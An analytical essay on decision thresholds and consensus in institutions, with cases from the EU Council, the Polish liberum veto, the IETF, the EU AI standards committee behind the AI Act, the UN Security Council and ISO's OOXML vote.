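A high threshold for everyday decisions, like one for amendments, blocks good proposals as well as bad ones. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In their account, raising the threshold reduces the harm members suffer from decisions that others impose on them, and unanimity eliminates it. But raising the threshold also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement, most steeply near unanimity, because each of the last few members can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the total burden from both. It can differ from one subject to another, and Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a threshold of one half.

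### What unanimity costs

Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If the rules require unanimity, a proposal passes with probability 0.95ⁿ in a body of n members. That is about 60% for ten members, the size of the international network of AI institutes. It is 25% for the 27 members of the European Union and 14% for 38, the number of founding members that China counted for WAICO in November 2026. For a proposal to have a 50% chance of passing among 38 members, each member would have to accept about 98% of proposals.

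A slightly weaker rule would let many more proposals pass. If the 27 could act despite one objection, 61% of proposals would pass, and if they could act despite two, 85% would.

With the same numbers, each of the 27 members dislikes five out of 100 proposals. A two-thirds rule would pass nearly all 100, including those five. Unanimity protects the member from the five, but it also blocks about 70 proposals that the member would have accepted. So unanimity is better for the member only if an unwanted decision harms it more than 14 times as much as a wanted one helps it. That could be true of a decision to share military secrets, but it is unlikely for one about the format of test reports.

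Real governments react to the same events and often side with allies, so unanimity is easier to reach than in the calculation, which treats their votes as independent. If the 27 formed three blocs of nine that always voted together, 86% of proposals would pass. An extra member whose position lies between those of the others may make no difference, as in the earlier example of five governments. Sponsors also rewrite proposals until they are acceptable, so requiring unanimity often leads to delay or a weaker text. But a veto also gives a member a reason to reject even a proposal it likes, in the hope of a concession.

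Member governments in the EU's Council usually decide by consensus, but Novak (2011) finds that this often conceals disagreement, because most governments have no interest in publicising a defeat. A government that expects to lose a vote may go along with the majority.

### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of Poland and Lithuania, is the extreme case. Its laws needed common consent, and it treated the laws of each session as a single package. One deputy could therefore use the liberum veto, or free veto, to end a session and void everything it had already agreed. Władysław Siciński was the first deputy to use it alone, in 1652, to stop a session from running past its time limit.

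Of the Polish parliament's roughly 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, and failure became more common over time. Under Augustus II, who died in 1733, 10 of 18 sessions failed. Under Augustus III, who reigned for the next 30 years, only one session passed any laws. Russia and Prussia could stop a reform they disliked by bribing one deputy to veto it.

The veto can't be the whole explanation. Deputies had needed common consent since the sixteenth century, and for a long time objectors usually gave way once most of the others agreed. The veto became ruinous after the country's great families became more divided and its neighbours grew stronger.

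Sessions without the veto also provide some evidence. Polish nobles could form a confederation, a temporary league whose parliament decided by majority. One such parliament reorganised the treasury and the army in 1764, and another passed the constitution of 1791, which abolished the veto. Poland could evidently make laws when it suspended the veto. But Russian troops supported the winning side in 1764, so the opposition was weaker too, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the rule.

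### How long European laws take

European legislation offers a better comparison because the same governments used two voting rules at the same time. The treaty article a proposal is based on determines whether the Council needs unanimity or a qualified majority. In the period of these studies, a qualified majority meant about five sevenths of the votes, weighted roughly by population.

Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, measured the time from proposal to Council decision for 5,183 binding laws that the European Commission proposed between 1984 and 1994. More than a quarter of the proposals were still pending at the end of 1995, and leaving these out would have made the process look faster than it was. Schulz and König therefore used survival analysis, which can include a pending proposal by treating the time it has been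 pending as a minimum.

An EU proposal waited an estimated 4.8 times as long under unanimity as under majority rule, after allowing for the policy area, the type of law, the year and the European Parliament's role. No other factor tested had as large an effect. In the raw data, though, majority rule had an advantage only in the first 300 days. After that, a pending proposal had about the same chance of adoption under either rule. Majority voting may have done little for proposals that were stuck, or the easier ones may already have passed, leaving only the hardest.

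*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub, 1999) analysed 1,141 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. A directive sets a goal and lets each country choose how to reach it. Golub left out other kinds of law because he considered many of them routine. From 1974 to 1979, directives that needed only a majority took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity. Unanimity therefore took nearly four times as long, close to Schulz and König's figure. From 1979, however, the difference shrank to 13%.

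Golub attributes the change to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and fought the other governments over the budget. His statistical model can't separate her effect from that of anything else that changed then, because it marks every proposal from 1979 onwards in the same way. But veto player theory would predict this result if the governments' positions had moved further apart.

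The two studies disagree more seriously about whether the Single European Act sped up lawmaking. The Act gave the European Parliament a larger role in most of the subjects it opened to majority voting. Schulz and König estimate that a formal role for the Parliament nearly quadruples the time a proposal takes, but that majority voting more than offsets this, so the two changes together shorten the time by about a fifth. Golub estimates that majority voting cuts the time by 13% and the Parliament's new procedure adds 147%, so the two changes together more than double it. On Golub's figures, Scharpf was right to doubt the Act's effect, though partly because of the delay from the Parliament's new procedure, which he had not mentioned as a reason.

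The raw figures don't show whether voting rules change results by themselves. The median wait rose from around 110 days for proposals made between 1984 and 1988 to 392 days for those made in 1993, but the Community was also taking on more work and more contentious subjects. An individual proposal can move faster under majority rule even while the system as a whole slows down.

Golub also found no measurable delay in decisions under either rule when the Community grew from nine members to twelve between 1981 and 1986. If members decided independently, the chance of unanimous agreement in the earlier arithmetic would have fallen from 63% to 54%. Golub suggests that countries joined only after they had shown they could live with the existing laws, so each enlargement brought in members who already agreed with much of what the others wanted.

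### An argument about samples

*Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (König 2008) disputes the choice to study only directives. The Council's agenda separates items that ministers approve without debate from items they discuss, which gives a rough measure of controversy. Between 1987 and 1993, ministers discussed 362 regulations but only 129 directives. Golub could reply that they discussed a larger share of the directives (27%) than of the regulations (16%). In the late 1990s, however, they discussed 10% of directives and 17% of regulations.

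König's more damaging complaint is that several of Golub's findings changed when König and a co-author reanalysed the data, and that none of the models measured what the governments wanted, although Golub's explanations depend on it. König (2007) included the governments' positions in an analysis of all proposals from 1984 to 1999 and still found that majority voting made decisions easier.

Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, also argues that methodological faults made the conclusions of four earlier studies unreliable. One difficulty is that a proposal could start under unanimity and finish under majority rule if a new treaty took effect while it was pending. After correcting these faults, he still finds that majority voting sped up the most important kinds of law. He finds that enlargement did too, which is the reverse of what the independent-member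 arithmetic predicts.

The researchers agree on the direction of the effect but on little else. Because their samples and methods differ so much, that agreement is some evidence that the direction is right. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the estimate of 4.8 is probably too high as a measure of what the rule did by itself. More than two thirds of the proposals behind it concerned farming and trade, where the Council passes many minor measures by majority. Schulz and König adjusted for policy area, but they could not adjust for how controversial each proposal was.

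### Threatening a vote

A majority rule can matter even if nobody votes. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, describe a 1975 dispute in which only Ireland strongly opposed lower tariffs on several kinds of fish. A Commission official reported that the prospect of a vote "served to expedite agreement", because Ireland became more willing to compromise. The Council then adopted the measure under an article that required unanimity. Ireland gave way on salmon but won higher tariffs on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed.

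The wider study covers 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976. Golub and Ovádek found no evidence that a promise by government leaders in December 1974 to stop demanding unanimity on every question had any effect. Majority rule sped up adoption both before and after the promise. Before it, a directive that needed only a majority was about five times as likely to pass at any given moment as one that needed unanimity, while for regulations the ratio was 1.4. Golub and Ovádek conclude that the formal rules had been working all along, although officials at the time widely believed that an informal veto had replaced them.

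They also found in the archives that governments sometimes chose the voting rule to suit the issue. The Commission based 21 farm-tariff proposals on an article that allowed majority voting, and the Council moved 19 of them to an article that almost always required unanimity. The statistical analysis sorts proposals by the rule the Commission wanted, so it counts some laws that governments adopted unanimously as majority decisions.

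### Strict rules for difficult subjects

Founders tend to keep unanimity for subjects on which they already disagree. The European treaties allowed majority voting on much of farm and trade policy but required unanimity on taxes. If tax laws take longer to pass, that may be because governments disagree about tax, which is also why they insisted on a veto. Comparing the two rules therefore involves a selection problem, because the subjects under each rule already differed when the rules were chosen.

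A voting rule can appear to have a large effect when it has none, if the mix of easy and hard proposals differs between rules. Suppose that easy proposals take 100 days and hard ones 500, whatever the voting rule. If 80% of the proposals under majority rule are easy, the average time under that rule is 180 days. If only 20% of those under unanimity are easy, the average is 420 days. Unanimity then appears to more than double the time, although changing the rule would not save any.

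Selection can also hide a real effect of the voting rule. Under unanimity, a commission that expects a veto may never submit its most ambitious ideas, so researchers see only the proposals that someone thought could pass. A study of delay would therefore leave out laws that were never proposed.

Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure what made a subject difficult. A better approach is to follow the same kind of proposal before and after its voting rule changes and compare it with proposals whose rule stayed the same. If tax measures start to pass sooner after their rule changes and other laws do not, the rule is a likely cause. The European treaty reforms come close to this test, but governments chose which subjects to move to a new rule, perhaps because they had already begun to agree on them, and the Parliament gained new powers at the same time.

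Experiments deal with selection best because the researcher chooses the rule. In *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013), Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested Buchanan and Tullock's argument by having groups of three bargain over how to divide a sum of money, with delay made costly. Groups that needed everyone's consent delayed agreement more often than groups that needed only two votes. This is the cleanest evidence that a voting rule can cause delay without any difference in the issue or the people. It is less useful for predicting how much delay to expect among governments, which bargain over many issues at once, answer to voters and can refuse to return to negotiations.

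### More conflict under an unchanged rule

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which requires much more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. Each group's chair judges whether it has been reached. The IETF's founders in 1986 were mostly academic and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, the share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

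Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used this change to study how commercial conflict affects a body that works by consensus. He followed 2,601 draft documents that working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and counted the days between the first and last versions of each. He measured conflict by the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that were commercial in the year before the draft appeared. The idea is that people whose employers sell products have more to gain from one version of a standard than from another.

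Drafts in commercial groups might also take longer because they are more complicated. Simcoe therefore needed to compare them with documents that gave companies little reason to fight. The IETF publishes some documents only for information or experiment. The same groups review them in the same way, but the IETF does not endorse them, so no company has to redesign a product to match. Any delay that affects both kinds of document presumably comes from something other than commercial conflict.

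Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with documents that carried no endorsement. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra delay per standard. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days in a version that allowed for the possibility that authors had moved controversial standards onto the track without endorsement. Delay was greatest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies had the most new technology to protect.

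The study shows that a decision rule can become much harder to use without any change in its wording. Rough consensus suited a small community of researchers, but it became slow when it had to settle which company's technology would win. The same kind of drift has affected voluntary testing in Britain, and it may also be relevant to the European AI standards committee, whose standards have run late. The study doesn't show what majority voting would have done, because every working group used consensus.

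Some of the delay may have been useful. In Simcoe's model, waiting is efficient up to a point because the technology keeps improving. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until one gives up. If the side with the better proposal will hold out longer, delay helps select it. Picking a proposal at random would be quicker and is sometimes better overall. They find that letting a neutral party break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even if that party knows nothing about which proposal is better. An AI body could give a chair this power without lowering its voting threshold, although competing governments might struggle to agree on who is neutral.

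### Comparing organisations

One group of political scientists also compared 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011, tracking the yearly growth in the number of decisions made by each organisation's main body of member states. Decisions grew faster in organisations that made more use of majority voting. Giving companies and civil society groups access to the proceedings also went with faster growth, but mainly in organisations with more majority voting. The effect of the voting rule therefore seems to depend partly on other founding choices.

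This comparison between organisations helps check whether the European results are peculiar to Europe, but it is weaker evidence on causes. Counting decisions gives a minor budget adjustment the same weight as a major agreement. The selection problem is also worse between organisations than within one, because the members differ as well as the subjects. Some scholars expect democracies to accept majority voting more readily than autocracies do. If democracies also agree with each other more easily, organisations made up mostly of democracies would both use majority voting more and make more decisions.

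It can also be hard to tell which rule an organisation really uses. Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, recorded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in the use of consensus. She argues that consensus makes decisions more opaque. If so, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an objector under consensus used a real veto or gave way under pressure, and two organisations with the same written rule may work differently.

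### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to run experiments in which AI agents work under different institutional rules. These experiments are appealing because researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with governments.

*Who May Overrule the Agent* (Ali, 2026) comes closest to testing this. One language model proposes a policy, a second reviews it, and Ali applies two rules to the same review. Under the first rule, the reviewer's recommendation always replaces the proposal. Under the second, it does so only if the reviewer correctly shows that the proposal breaks a binding requirement and that the reviewer's alternative does not. In one set of tasks, reviewers under the first rule replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, for each of the two models tested. The second rule prevented all 85 replacements. But in another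 set, it blocked many improvements to proposals that met the requirement though they were not the best available.

The opinions were identical in each comparison, so the rule caused the whole difference. But the experiment concerns who may overrule a decision and has no voting threshold. The direction of the difference also follows partly from the design, since a reviewer who can't replace a correct proposal can't make the outcome worse. Ali says that the rules "do not reproduce democratic institutions". The results also depended on the model. When the reviewers could explicitly choose to keep a proposal, one model kept all 48 correct proposals and the other replaced them all.

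In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes a larger programme in which matched populations of agents would work under different rules. Such a study could vary the number of votes needed for a decision and measure delay directly, but Törnberg reports no results. He also warns that lessons from human institutions may not hold for AI agents. Results from agents may not carry over to governments either, because agents built on one model tend to share its errors and so may agree far more easily than governments do. Agents also have no companies to protect, and no outside option unless the experimenter provides one.

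## Consensus and delay in the European AI standards committee

The European AI standards committee decides by consensus. It finished its first standard 15 months after the original deadline. By then the EU had postponed some of the main duties in its AI Act, partly because companies had no standards to follow. Many things besides the consensus rule could have slowed the committee, so the case is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. It is better evidence of what happens when people with authority over a consensus body lose patience with it.

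### Why an AI law depends on a private committee

Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses people for loans. A company selling such software must use suitable training data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act contains little detail on how to measure either.

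Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The European Commission requests them from recognised European standards organisations, reviews the finished texts and, if satisfied, cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that authorities must then treat the company's system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

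Companies don't have to use the standards. A seller of recruitment software can show in its own way that its training data were suitable, but it can't know in advance whether a regulator will agree. The law can therefore apply without standards, though complying is then harder and riskier, probably most of all for small companies without legal departments. The people who write the standards thus affect when the law can work well, although they have no formal say over when it applies.

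The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. By October 2026 it had requested none for general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research briefing. Developers of those models can follow a code of practice instead, but this gives them no presumption of conformity.

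### From draft to vote

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including Britain, Türkiye and several others outside the EU. They founded their AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Experts join through their national standards bodies and draft the standards in working groups. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

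Consensus has a looser meaning in European standards work than in most intergovernmental bodies. It requires general agreement, with no sustained opposition on important points from any significant interest, but not unanimity. The person running a working group can declare consensus over a lone objector, but this is much harder if, say, several large companies or the consumer groups keep objecting.

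Once the experts have a draft, it goes to a public enquiry, in which the national members gather comments and vote. The experts then revise the text, and the members hold a formal vote on the final version. Under the organisations' internal regulations, at least 55% of the members voting must approve it, and the approving members' countries must have at least 65% of the total population of the countries voting. No country can block a standard alone at this stage.

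EN 18286, which covers how AI providers should manage quality, was the first standard to complete the whole process. The Commission requested it in May 2023, and the enquiry draft is dated October 2025. A formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

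Twenty-nine of the 41 months from request to citation had passed before the enquiry began. Majority voting at the end could save little time, because nobody could vote until the experts had agreed on a draft.

### Explanations for the delay

The Commission's request of May 2023 set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline. The Parliament's briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives it as August 2026. The latter is a presentation by the Danish standards body, which provides the committee's secretariat. Only EN 18286 was out by August 2026, so most of the standards were late under either deadline.

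The Danish presentation attributes the delay to technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to writing standards. It contains little about poor management, as one would expect from the committee's own account.

There is good independent evidence that technical difficulty contributed to the delay. Adopting an existing international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, would have been an obvious shortcut, but the Commission ruled it out because it rests on a different idea of risk. An organisation can use it to manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts. The Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later that they had found problems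 with the standards' level of detail, scope and structure, and with how the standards fitted together. The drafts would have needed more work to fix these problems even if everyone in the committee had agreed.

The late start also matters, though the committee had existed since 2021. The Commission requested the standards before lawmakers had settled the text of the AI Act, which the EU published only in July 2024. The committee then had nine months to match the standards to the final law. That deadline was probably unrealistic under any decision rule, and part of the delay comes from setting an optimistic date.

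Inexperience and size are harder to separate from consensus as causes of delay. A newcomer who doesn't know how to word a requirement slows a working group under any rule, because somebody has to rewrite their text. But under majority rule the others could outvote a newcomer who kept raising the same point, while under consensus they have to persuade enough of the objectors. Adding people has a similar effect only if they widen the range of views, as in the five-government example. They probably do in JTC 21, where companies, trade unions, consumer groups and children's rights advocates discuss what counts as acceptable bias.

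The consensus rule alone doesn't explain why some standards were so late. All the drafts began under it, but the quality management standard was ready for its enquiry in October 2025 while six others were far behind. The fast-tracked drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Agreement on these subjects has been particularly difficult, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The consensus rule may have turned that disagreement into delay, but these are also the subjects on which measurement is hardest, and no second committee worked on them under a different rule for comparison.

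### The shortcut of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC each have a technical board above their committees. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the boards told JTC 21 to form a small group of its active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

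| Stage | Usual route | Route for the six drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A working group writes the text by consensus | A small group finishes the text and the working group comments |
| Enquiry | Members vote, and the experts then deal with their comments | Members vote, and comments wait for the next version if the result is positive |
| Formal vote | Members vote on the revised text | None if the enquiry result is positive |

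The leaders of several standards projects objected within days. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they asked to restore the consensus process and argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. CMS reports that some committee members also warned of serious unintended consequences.

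The standards bodies replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. In their view, the decision balanced speed with openness and consensus.

Their defence is persuasive on openness but less so on consensus. A working group that can only comment has lost its power to hold up a text. Losing the formal vote matters too. On the usual route, a country that dislikes one clause of a draft it otherwise likes can support the draft at the enquiry and expect the experts to look at the clause before the final vote. For the six drafts, it has to accept the clause for now or vote against the whole text. This gives the small drafting group a good deal of agenda power, since it decides what text the members must accept or reject.

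However, the project leaders were defending their own control over the drafts. Their complaint about the internal rules is also disputable, because CMS says the boards relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure. National members can still reject a bad draft at the enquiry.

So far the shortcut has had little visible success. According to the Parliament's briefing, every harmonised standard for the Act except EN 18286 was still in development on 21 October 2026, a year after the decision. EN 18286 doesn't count as a success for the shortcut, because its draft was ready for the enquiry when the boards met and members apparently held the formal vote as usual. If disagreement had been the only serious obstacle, a small group with the power to settle the text should have got at least one of the six published by then, or come close. EN 18286 took about nine months from enquiry to publication,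 so the other drafts probably weren't ready for an enquiry until well into 2026. That suggests much of the difficulty lay in the subject matter, although a new group also needs time to get started.

### How the EU changed its dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them as part of a wider plan to simplify EU digital law, as Euronews (2025) reported. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

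The new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

Missing standards were only one of the official reasons for the change. The opening of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a heavier burden than expected to delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. Some supporters of the wider simplification plan might have wanted a postponement anyway. The postponement therefore can't be attributed to the committee alone, though it would have been much harder to justify if the standards had been ready.

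The Commission had wanted to tie the law even more closely to the committee. Under its proposal, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the governments rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

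This was probably a wise choice, because under the Commission's version a company that dislikes the duties would have gained a month without them for every month it held up a standard in the committee, at least until the final limit. With a fixed date, holding out mostly shortens the time companies have to use the standard before the duties begin. It is unknown whether anyone has stalled on purpose. But the EU has now moved the dates once, so a company might reasonably expect it to move them again if the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027.

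CEN's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), appeared in a Slovenian edition dated July 2026. The equivalent edition of EN 18286 was dated 1 January 2026, nine and a half months before the Commission cited the final standard. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be ready in April 2027, more than seven months before the duties start. The drafts on datasets and bias could easily take longer.

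### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, argues that a few large companies dominate the committee. In January 2025 the group counted 143 members and classed 55% as working for companies or consultancies. The committee's own survey, which began two months later, found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts.

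Both could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. This is hard to check because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attended or whom they work for. The Commission admits it has no official figures.

The number of participants from each group is a poor guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU funds such organisations to take part in standards work, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC across all subjects. But the Commission's evaluation found that long procedures and the expense of attending them still limit what these organisations can do. A large company can send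 experts to meetings for five years far more easily than a charity can, so a slow process favours the participants with the most money, whatever the voting rule.

The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because companies have the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It also rejects conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The need for expertise is a fair reason to include these people, but a weaker reason to keep their affiliations secret, since disclosing an employer would exclude nobody.

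Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In her decision of 25 November 2026, she found none. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews their work properly before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. Her inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether big companies dominate the drafting.

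### Was the delay locked in?

The outcome tested here is that the committee can't finish its standards on time because it works by consensus. The case that this outcome is stable is weak. The consensus rule lasted from 2021 until October 2025, when the first serious attempt to get around it succeeded, six months after the committee missed its original deadline.

What the members wanted depends on who counts as a member. The national standards bodies, which formally own the process, chose speed through their delegates on the technical boards. Some experts leading the projects objected. Nearly everyone would probably have liked the standards sooner, but the committee's proceedings are closed, so it is hard to tell how many experts would have given up the power to object in return.

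The delay was probably also foreseen. CEN and CENELEC had worked by consensus for decades before they founded JTC 21, and they knew that consensus was slow. The lawmakers had planned for missing standards too, since the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in their place. They are less likely to have expected the committee to delay the law itself. Consensus probably added to the delay, but the short time allowed, the faults in the drafts and the slow progress since the shortcut suggest that the committee would have missed its April 2025 deadline even under majority rule.

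The case therefore fits the view that rules give way to power better than the view that they become harder to change, so it isn't a good example of an unintended equilibrium. The boards had authority over the committee and didn't need its consent. The Commission, which funds some of the work and can refuse to cite a standard, says it had urged the two organisations to deal with the delay. It could also threaten to bypass them with common specifications, though it had no plans to do so in February 2026. The experts had no comparable threat, because others would finish the drafts if they walked out.

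Conversion, the use of an existing institution for a new purpose, helps explain how the delays began. Companies have long used consensus to agree on things like video formats, where everyone gains from having a common standard and a firm that dislikes the result can often ignore it. The EU used the same procedure to fill in the details of a mandatory law on safety and fundamental rights. Losing an argument there has more serious consequences, so participants have more reason to hold out, as companies did over the internet standards that Simcoe studied.

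The hardening view could still prove partly right, because the boards left the general rule in place and called their measure temporary. Once the six standards are out, JTC 21 is supposed to start immediately on new versions that deal with the comments it set aside. If the working groups write those versions by consensus again, the old rule will have outlasted the temporary measure.

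## Do founding members keep their advantage?

The experts who led the European AI standards projects lost control of six drafts because the boards above them had the authority to take it away. The members of an international body usually have no authority above them, so its founding states are better placed to keep whatever position they gave themselves.

Founders can gain three advantages from being first. They can write a reserved seat or a veto for themselves into the founding text, control who joins later, and choose the first staff and projects, which are already in place when later members join.

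Control over admission can give members control over other decisions. Suppose ten states found a body that requires a two-thirds majority for decisions but only a simple majority to admit new members. Six of the ten want light testing of AI models, but they need seven votes. They can use their six votes to admit two states that agree with them, which gives them eight votes out of twelve, exactly two thirds.

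### A seat written into the charter

The UN Charter of 1945 gave China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States permanent seats on the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member and can impose sanctions or authorise military action. Six other states served two-year terms. A decision needed seven of the eleven votes, and any permanent member could veto it by voting against it, unless it was procedural. Many smaller states disliked this arrangement. At the founding conference in San Francisco, Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, but lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

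Article 108 of the charter protects the arrangement. Two thirds of the UN's members must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore block an amendment to abolish the veto, just as the member at 10 in the earlier example of five governments could block a proposal to end the unanimity rule.

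UN members have enlarged the Security Council only once. By the end of 1963, the UN had grown from 51 members to 113, largely because former colonies had joined, but the Council still had 11 seats. On 17 December 1963, the General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected seats and raise the number of votes needed for a Council decision from seven to nine. Among the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five later ratified the amendment, which took effect on 31 August 1965.

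The Security Council's five permanent members probably ratified the amendment because refusing would have hurt them more than accepting. Both sides in the Cold War wanted the support of the new African and Asian states, and the amendment left the permanent seats and the veto alone. The five did lose some control over procedural questions, because the ten elected members can now reach the required nine votes without any of them. Before the amendment, there were only six elected members, one short of the seven votes then required.

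Later reformers wanted new permanent seats, which proved much harder to win. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council of 25 with six new permanent seats, for themselves and two African states, and offered to postpone the new members' use of the veto for at least 15 years. The African Union wanted 26 seats and an immediate veto for new permanent members. A third group, which included Italy and Pakistan, wanted ten more elected seats and no new permanent ones.

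None of the three plans came to a vote. The four governments needed votes from 128 of the UN's 191 members. Without the African Union's 52 members, they would have needed 128 of the remaining 139, while their regional rivals campaigned against them. Formal negotiations among governments began in 2009 and have not produced an amendment.

The challengers could not agree among themselves, so the permanent members have not had to block a reform at the ratification stage. Any country in a region can hope to fill a new elected seat in turn, but only one can win a new permanent seat, and the winner's neighbours may feel worse off. The veto may still have influenced the bargaining, since China opposed a permanent seat for Japan and everybody knew it could refuse to ratify one.

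Two of the reserved seats have also passed to different governments. In 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to recognise the government in Beijing as China's representative instead of the one in Taiwan. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991. Neither change required an amendment, and the charter still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union.

Permanent members have an informal advantage in staffing too. Since 1997 every head of UN peacekeeping has been French, and since 2007 every head of humanitarian affairs has been British, though the charter reserves neither post for a particular country. It is hard to say how much of this comes from being founders, since large contributors and military powers might get such jobs anyway.

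### An open door at ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) protects founders much less. Its members are national standards bodies, and in 2007 any of them could join its joint committee on information technology as a participating member, with a full vote, simply by asking.

That year the committee voted on Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO standard, and some governments were considering requiring standard formats for their stored documents. Microsoft therefore had a strong commercial reason to want approval. IBM, which backed OpenDocument, lobbied against it.

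OOXML could pass only if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members were in favour and no more than a quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies were against. Abstentions didn't count in either calculation.

In the run-up to the 2 September 2007 deadline, eleven national bodies became participating members, taking the total from 30 to 41. Nine of the eleven voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. OOXML still failed both tests, with 53% support among participating members and 26% opposition overall. The national bodies then had until 29 March 2008 to change their votes. Support rose to 75% and opposition fell to 14%, so the format passed.

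Removing the eleven newcomers from both counts gives a rough idea of their effect.

| Votes of participating members | Yes | No | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007, all members | 17 | 15 | 53% |
| September 2007, without the newcomers | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| March 2008, all members | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| March 2008, without the newcomers | 16 | 6 | 73% |

OOXML would have failed in 2007 and passed in 2008 even without the newcomers, though they made the 2007 result look much closer. It passed because established members, namely Britain, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Denmark, Ireland and the Czech Republic, switched from no to yes after the format's sponsors had responded to about 3,500 comments.

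Easy entry may have mattered more inside the national bodies, where committees of companies and experts decided how each country would vote. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before its meeting and helped produce a large majority for OOXML. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in return for taking part, an offer the company said was a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once.

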